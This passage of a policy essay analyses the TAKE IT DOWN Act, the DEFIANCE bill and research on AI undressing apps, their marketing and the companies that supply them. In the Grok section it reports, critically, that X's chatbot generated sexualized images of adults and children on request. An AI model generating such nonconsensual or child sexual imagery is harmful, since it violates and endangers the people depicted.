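In her February 2025 article, Williams argued that the removal duty endangered lawful speech. She relied partly on a letter in which CDT, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and other groups called the duty "likely unconstitutional" because it had no exceptions for commercial pornography or matters of public concern. The groups also warned that the 48-hour limit would push platforms toward unreliable automated filters.

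Williams also feared that officials would use a law against deepfakes to suppress legal adult content, sex education and information about LGBTQ+ people. Conservatives had just won control of every branch of the federal government, and about a dozen states had passed laws restricting access to pornography. She thought Senator Ted Cruz, a co-sponsor, was encouraging the confusion between abuse and pornography by promoting the bill as protection for teenagers against "deepfake 'revenge porn.'"

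Others shared her concern when the bill passed. In *A “Victory for Survivors” or “Bittersweet News”* (2025), Williams quotes Mary Anne Franks, president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, who called the removal duty a "poison pill" that would probably hurt more victims than it helped. Her criticism carries weight because much of the Act's criminal language comes from a model law she first drafted in 2013. Jason Kelley of the EFF warned that politicians, including President Trump, could use the Act to make platforms remove lawful speech they disliked. Trump had said publicly, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too".

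Jankowicz supported the bill anyway. She told Williams that while deciding, she thought back to the morning she discovered deepfakes of herself. She wrote that young women were facing the same thing with no recourse and "couldn't wait another moment".

Bond, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, thinks the Act is constitutional. He argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect NCII, because it is obscene, involves children or forms part of another crime. Even if courts disagreed, he says, the law is narrow and serves a compelling interest in protecting privacy. As for political misuse, he points out that the FTC could already harass platforms using its broad powers over unfair business practices.

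Bond says that the critics have misread the Act, since it borrows its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law, and that definition excludes commercial pornography and matters of public concern. His case is good for the criminal offence, where a prosecutor must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, but weaker for the removal duty. Congress wrote a separate public-concern condition into the offence, which would be unnecessary if the definition already contained one, and wrote none into the removal duty. A news photograph that shows someone naked without their consent could therefore be safe from prosecution but still subject to removal.

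False requests are probably the bigger danger. A platform risks a large penalty if it leaves up a reported image, but it has immunity if it removes a lawful image in good faith and the circumstances made the image look unlawful. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the result is "shoot first, ask questions never". Unlike the copyright law that Li's team used, the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't let the person who posted the material contest its removal, and it doesn't penalize false claims. In that team's experiment, all 25 of the copyright notices X acted on came from people who didn't exist, which suggests that platforms check very little when they have a legal reason to act quickly.

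The Regulatory Review suggests that Congress may have deliberately left out a way to contest removals, to spare victims a second ordeal. That is a fair reason, since the person contesting would often be the abuser, but it doesn't explain why there is no penalty for lying in a report. Frank Pallone, a House Democrat, proposed an amendment against false reports, but it failed.

Williams's preferred alternatives avoid this problem rather than solve it. She argued that the SHIELD and DEFIANCE bills showed how Congress could punish abusers without restricting lawful speech. SHIELD would make it a federal crime to distribute intimate images without consent or to threaten to do so. DEFIANCE would give victims a right to sue, although Williams describes it as a bill to criminalize sharing. Both bills target the abuser, not the platform, so neither would get an image offline in two days. A right to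 sue is also of little use to a woman who can't find out who made the image. The better argument for her side is that Congress could have kept the removal duty and added the safeguards that CDT and Pallone proposed.

DEFIANCE would still fill a gap by letting victims sue anyone who knowingly made a sexual deepfake of them, even if the maker never shared it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page tracking the bill. Williams's coworker would be liable for $150,000, or $250,000 if the case involved stalking, harassment or sexual assault. Labeling the image as fake would be no defense. In 2023, Williams doubted that damages would deter people, but these sums would ruin most people financially.

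She was right that speech advocates could accept such a bill. CDT, which opposed the removal duty, had endorsed DEFIANCE in its *DEFIANCE Act Endorsement Letter* (2024). The Senate passed the bill in 2024, but it stalled in the House. The Senate passed it again on January 13, 2026. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports that Hilton went back to the Capitol on November 17 to ask for a House vote. The House had not voted by early December. If Congress adjourns before it does, the bill's supporters will have to start again.

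### Enforcement since May 2026

Most large companies have at least built forms for reporting sexual deepfakes. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline and found some way to report them on all except Apple's App Store. Several were hard to find, and Bluesky's required an account. Harlan and colleagues found that the reporting systems they studied were confusing and onerous, and that most platforms tended to keep a reported image visible instead of removing it as a precaution. Both studies looked at forms and policies but did not measure how often platforms remove an image within 48 hours. Nobody seems to have repeated Li's experiment since the duty took effect.

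Evidence about wrongful removals is just as scarce. The Act doesn't require companies to publish how many requests they receive, grant or refuse, and Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges them to add those numbers to their regular transparency reports. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether Williams's fear about lawful speech has come true.

The FTC (2026) began enforcement on the day of the deadline and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests. The removal duty doesn't appear to have faced a constitutional challenge yet, and the FTC doesn't appear to have taken a platform to court under the Act. But in June 2026 the Justice Department announced a criminal case over websites that allegedly published AI-generated NCII, and it seized their domain names, according to the law firm ZwillGen's guide *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026).

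The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer undressing tools, objecting that they had no process for removal requests. A removal process is an odd requirement for a business whose product is the abuse, but the removal duty gives the agency few other grounds for action. Harlan and colleagues point out that the Act leaves unclear what AI companies owe anyone if they make image generators but don't see themselves as hosts of users' content.

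Grok is the hardest case, because X hosts the images and its own chatbot makes them. Harlan and colleagues cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated 3 million sexualized images of adults and children within days of X making its image editing more prominent in late 2025. They don't explain how the group arrived at the figure, and it isn't a count of explicit deepfakes, since many of the pictures put people in bikinis. X must now remove a nonconsensual intimate image when the victim asks, but Grok could then produce another. Section 230 may protect the company less than usual here, because it covers what users publish and the company's own model made these images. Mike Masnick reports on Techdirt that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases after reports from X, that people have sued xAI, the company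 behind Grok, and that xAI has sued a user. Minnesota has gone further with a law against undressing technology itself. xAI challenged it under the First Amendment, and in September 2026 a judge ruled against the company, partly because it had waited almost three months to sue. Masnick still considers the law too broad, because it covers images of the inner thigh and applies even when the person depicted has consented.

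## How undressing apps make the abuse ordinary

Williams argues in *There Are No Limits!* that the design and marketing of undressing apps encourage men to treat sexual abuse as normal. The journal *Violence Against Women* published the paper online in November 2025, months before Minnesota passed its law.

Williams used content analysis, in which a researcher decides what to look for in a body of material, records what they find in each item, then counts and interprets the results. She recorded what the apps could do, how their operators advertised and made money from them, and what the operators promised in their policies. This kind of study can show what operators sell and whom they want as customers, but not what those customers think, because it examines the apps rather than their users.

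### How 101 apps became 29

Williams began with 101 candidate apps. According to Bernard, she dropped apps that no longer worked, duplicates, apps in Russian and apps that didn't appear to "primarily exist for the creation of NCII". For legal and ethical reasons, she also dropped apps that didn't require users or the people depicted to be adults.

The age rule probably makes the industry look better than it is. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 undressing sites in July 2024. Six never asked users to confirm they were 18, and 13 had no rule that the person in the photograph had to be an adult. Operators without an age rule seem unlikely to have other safeguards, so Williams's sample may overstate how common safeguards are. Her study also can't show how the apps are used against children, which matters a great deal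 given the school cases. The effect of leaving out Russian-language apps is harder to judge, but her figures don't describe that market.

### What the apps offer

All 29 apps could make sexual images of women, but only 12 could make them of men. Williams attributes the difference to training data that consists mainly of women's bodies. The other 17 apps turn a photograph of a man into an image with female sexual characteristics. One app put its tools for men in a "gay section", apparently on the assumption that every user was male.

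The women in the marketing pictures were almost all white or Asian and looked to be in their late teens or early twenties. Operators appealed to desire and fantasy, but also described the apps as a means of creative expression and invited users to join a community of creators. One operator used a term from feminist film criticism to boast that its product "effectively subjects female bodies to the male gaze".

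Gibson and colleagues found much the same focus on women at 19 of their 20 sites. Two of the researchers coded the first ten sites separately, and their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Williams's claim about the intended customer is well supported, since two teams reached this result with different samples.

Of the 29 apps in her evidence on price, 26 offered a free tier or trial, and six sold single images or small bundles. But the free versions may be limited. Eight of the sites that Gibson and colleagues studied offered free undressing, and all eight blurred the image or covered it with a large watermark to sell the paid version. Paying still cost very little, as little as 6 cents an image on the cheapest site. In a summary for USENIX, a computing association, the researchers compare an average of 64 cents on these sites with $87.50 for a custom deepfake video on a forum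 that has since closed. A video takes more work than a still image, but that hardly accounts for such a large difference.

All but one of the apps Williams studied had a privacy policy, and these typically assured users that the operator would delete their images automatically or keep them only for a limited time. Bernard takes this as a sign that operators know the images could compromise the user. This is weak evidence, because ordinary apps have privacy policies too. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) found privacy policies for 133 of 155 face-swap apps that aren't advertised for undressing. The assurances may also be unreliable, since Gibson and colleagues could create accounts on 17 sites but found a way to delete them on only one.

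Almost half of the apps Williams examined had a procedure for removing images, in some cases specifically for those made without consent. An operator who writes such a procedure can hardly claim not to know how customers use the product. The procedure helps a victim only if she knows which app made the image. Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, quotes the city attorney, David Chiu, saying this is "almost impossible to determine".

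### From objectification to normalization

Objectification means treating a person as a thing for others to use. Williams argues that the apps do this by design, because the user can strip a woman, dress her and put her in sexual poses regardless of what she wants. The marketing presents that control as the attraction. On this account, the product itself objectifies women, whatever a customer does with the image afterwards.

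Williams's description of the product holds for the apps as operators now sell them, though an operator could reply that people may use the app on pictures of themselves or of a willing partner. Only half of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied mentioned the consent of the person depicted, most of them in a single sentence of their terms of service, and none checked for it. Such checks are possible, since adult sites already verify the identity of performers.

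Williams argues that low prices, a community of users and protection from consequences all help normalize the abuse. About two thirds of the apps she studied gave users discounts or credits for recruiting others, which she calls an incentive to "introduce others to the practice". She concludes that the apps are "vehicles of systemic GBV" (gender-based violence) and that fear of them discourages women from taking part in public life.

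This argument combines two claims, that the apps make the abuse more common and that they make it more acceptable. Her data support the first fairly well, at least as a description of what operators are trying to do. Recruitment rewards are her best evidence, because they show operators paying to create demand rather than only meeting it. The second claim requires evidence about attitudes, preferably from the same questions asked over several years. Gibson and colleagues describe opposition to nonconsensual use as the dominant public view, which suggests that the abuse is still widely considered unacceptable even though it has become easy. Daffalla and colleagues, however, cite research in which people judged sexual deepfakes more leniently when the victim was a celebrity. Neither finding shows whether the apps have changed attitudes.

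Williams links the language of creative expression to earlier research on image-based sexual abuse, which suggests that abusers "often do not recognize their behavior as innately harmful". Advertising is only indirect evidence of this, since it reflects what operators expect customers to like. ISD has more direct evidence in its collection of nearly 110,000 posts, about a quarter of them news coverage. One user of an anonymous forum argued that undressing a woman couldn't be illegal because the "naked version" doesn't exist. Others said women were "asking for it". Forum members called the people who made images for them "wizards", and some makers said they did it for the approval.

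Within these groups the abuse is normal and even brings status. But some users clearly understood the harm. One asked for pictures of a teacher to put her job at risk. People who post requests on a public forum may also differ from customers who pay for an image and tell nobody, who leave researchers little to study. In *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn et al. (2025) draw on accounts from perpetrators and victims. They warn of a "substantive risk" from easy tools, the normalization of sexualizing people without consent and a tendency to minimize the harm.

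The claim about women's withdrawal from public life has the least support. ISD says that earlier research documents such effects, especially for women in politics, but it didn't try to measure them itself. The UN Women survey that Williams helped analyze can't isolate the effect of undressing apps either. A better test would be to ask women whether they know about the apps and whether that has changed what they post. Many may not know about them, as ICMEC Australia (2026), introducing a survey of university students, describes public knowledge of the apps as limited. Women who haven't heard of the apps can't be reacting to them, though they may well fear deepfakes in general.

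### Apps that nobody sells for this purpose

Williams chose apps that appeared to exist mainly for making nonconsensual intimate images. This made sense for a study of marketing, but it makes some of her conclusions partly circular, since apps chosen for their abusive purpose are likely to have abusive advertising. Her selection also leaves out apps that can make the same images but are described as harmless.

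Daffalla and colleagues collected 420 face-swap apps from the Apple and Google stores and tested the 155 that worked and let a user combine any two pictures. They used four pairs of AI-generated images, each with a clothed person's face and a nude body, covering men and women with lighter and darker skin. All four swaps worked in 109 apps, or 70 percent. Another 16 apps blocked some of the swaps, and only 30 blocked them all. None of the 155 store descriptions mentioned undressing.

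An app's popularity and terms of service made no measurable difference to whether it was safe. The app store's rules may matter more. In the store that requires generative AI apps to block prohibited content, 59 percent of the apps allowed every swap, compared with 80 percent in the store without such a rule.

A sample like Williams's therefore misses a large part of the supply. Her argument about marketing doesn't apply to these apps, because their developers don't glorify the violation of women. But many do encourage users to put real people into pictures. Of the 155 apps, 45 promoted swaps with friends and family, and 33 of those allowed every nude swap in the audit. This may make the abuse ordinary in a different way, because an app someone uses for a holiday joke can also make a nude image of the same friend or relative. The audit tested what the apps allow, so it doesn't show how many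 people use them for abuse.

ISD also defined its subject more broadly than Williams did, including general image editors without adequate safeguards. It found 181 websites in March 2026 and estimated their combined audience at over 40 million unique visitors a month. Of the 163 sites that people in the UK could reach, two verified users' ages.

### The business behind the apps

Traffic estimates depend heavily on which sites researchers count. Indicator (2025) recorded more than 10 million visits to ten leading undressing sites in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier. ISD's top ten received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026, or about 54 million a month. Growth alone is unlikely to explain the gap. ISD's list includes general editing sites, and some of their visitors presumably wanted to do something other than create undressed images.

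Revenue is harder to estimate because the operators hide it. In July 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 sites for Indicator and published what they believed was the first estimate of the industry's turnover, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. ISD found one operator who claimed to have paid promoters over $2.6 million in commissions, at up to 40 percent of the sales they brought in. If that is true, those sales came to at least $6.5 million for a single site. In *Broken Promises*, a January 2026 investigation of mobile apps, the Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women. ISD reports that these had earned $117 million, though that total includes money from customers who used them for other things.

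The operators depend on well-known companies. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites, and that users could sign in to 53 of them with a Google account. ISD found that 104 of its 181 sites used Cloudflare. It says there is no suggestion that such suppliers know what their customers are doing, but Indicator points out that technology companies often make money from serving these sites. Now that so much reporting has been published, it is becoming harder for suppliers to excuse themselves by saying they didn't know.

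Meta's advertising business is the best-documented case. Indicator found over 25,000 ads for undressing tools on Facebook and Instagram in 2025, although Meta had announced in June that it was building technology to detect them. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (2026) reports another 11,336 since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7 percent of these, but 5,909 of the 11,336 promoted sites or came from publishers that Indicator had already documented and shared with the company. Meta said that criminals were adapting their tactics to avoid moderation. Katie Paul, who runs the Tech Transparency Project, replied that Meta could stop the ads before they appear but would lose revenue if it did.

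Blocking the ads would probably hurt new services more than established ones. According to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*, the ads mostly promote smaller services, while the most popular ones get customers through adult websites and content creators and seem to have many repeat users. This is consistent with ISD's figures, in which display ads brought in under 3 percent of visits to its top ten sites and just over half came from people who went directly to the address. But the ads matter more to Williams's argument than their share of traffic suggests, because they reach people who weren't looking for such a tool and appear in the same feed as their friends' photographs.

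### Action against operators and suppliers

Williams concludes that an effective policy "requires moving beyond takedown obligations" to address the infrastructure, financial incentives and cultural attitudes that encourage the abuse. She thinks consistent enforcement is nearly impossible at present, because the people who make deepfakes are relatively anonymous, the apps are decentralized and American platforms have broad legal immunity. The TAKE IT DOWN Act did little to change the supply at first. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* reports that ten undressing services were still present on mainstream platforms in the two weeks after the Act passed.

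San Francisco has gone after the operators directly. Chiu sued those behind 16 websites in August 2024, and by February 2026 two defendants had settled and 11 of the sites had shut down, at least in California. But closing a site doesn't necessarily stop its operator. ISD examined 28 sites closely and found at least 12 groups with signs of common ownership, and operators seemed to keep spare sites in case they lost one. None of the 14 companies it could identify was registered solely in a jurisdiction with transparent ownership rules.

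Cutting off the money could work better. Gibson and colleagues point to earlier research on a spam network whose profits all passed through three banks. Identifying those banks allowed researchers to halt the operation. Undressing sites are less vulnerable to this approach because 17 of the 20 accepted cryptocurrency, and five accepted nothing else. Hosting is more concentrated, so a few suppliers could disrupt many sites, but ISD warns that operators can move quickly and that suppliers would have to act together.

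The app stores show how much voluntary action can achieve. Both removed most of the apps that the Tech Transparency Project reported in January 2026. The group's April follow-up, *Dangerous by Design*, found that about 40 percent of the apps it tested in each store could still undress women. By June, ISD could find no apps that openly advertised the function. That is progress, but such searches would miss the face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested.

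Some governments have decided to ban the tools. Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, makes supplying them a crime, though ISD says it is too early to judge the law's effect. In May, the European Union was planning to ban undressing apps and general-purpose apps that lack safeguards against undressing, according to Daffalla and colleagues. A ban that broad would cover the apps that Williams's sample left out. It would still be hard to enforce against developers abroad, and only three of the 70 Android apps in the audit came from the United States.

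Cultural attitudes are much harder to change by law. ISD recommends that schools teach about gender stereotypes and healthy relationships, and that money be set aside to train teachers. This fits Williams's diagnosis, but ISD doesn't measure whether such lessons would make anyone less likely to use the apps.
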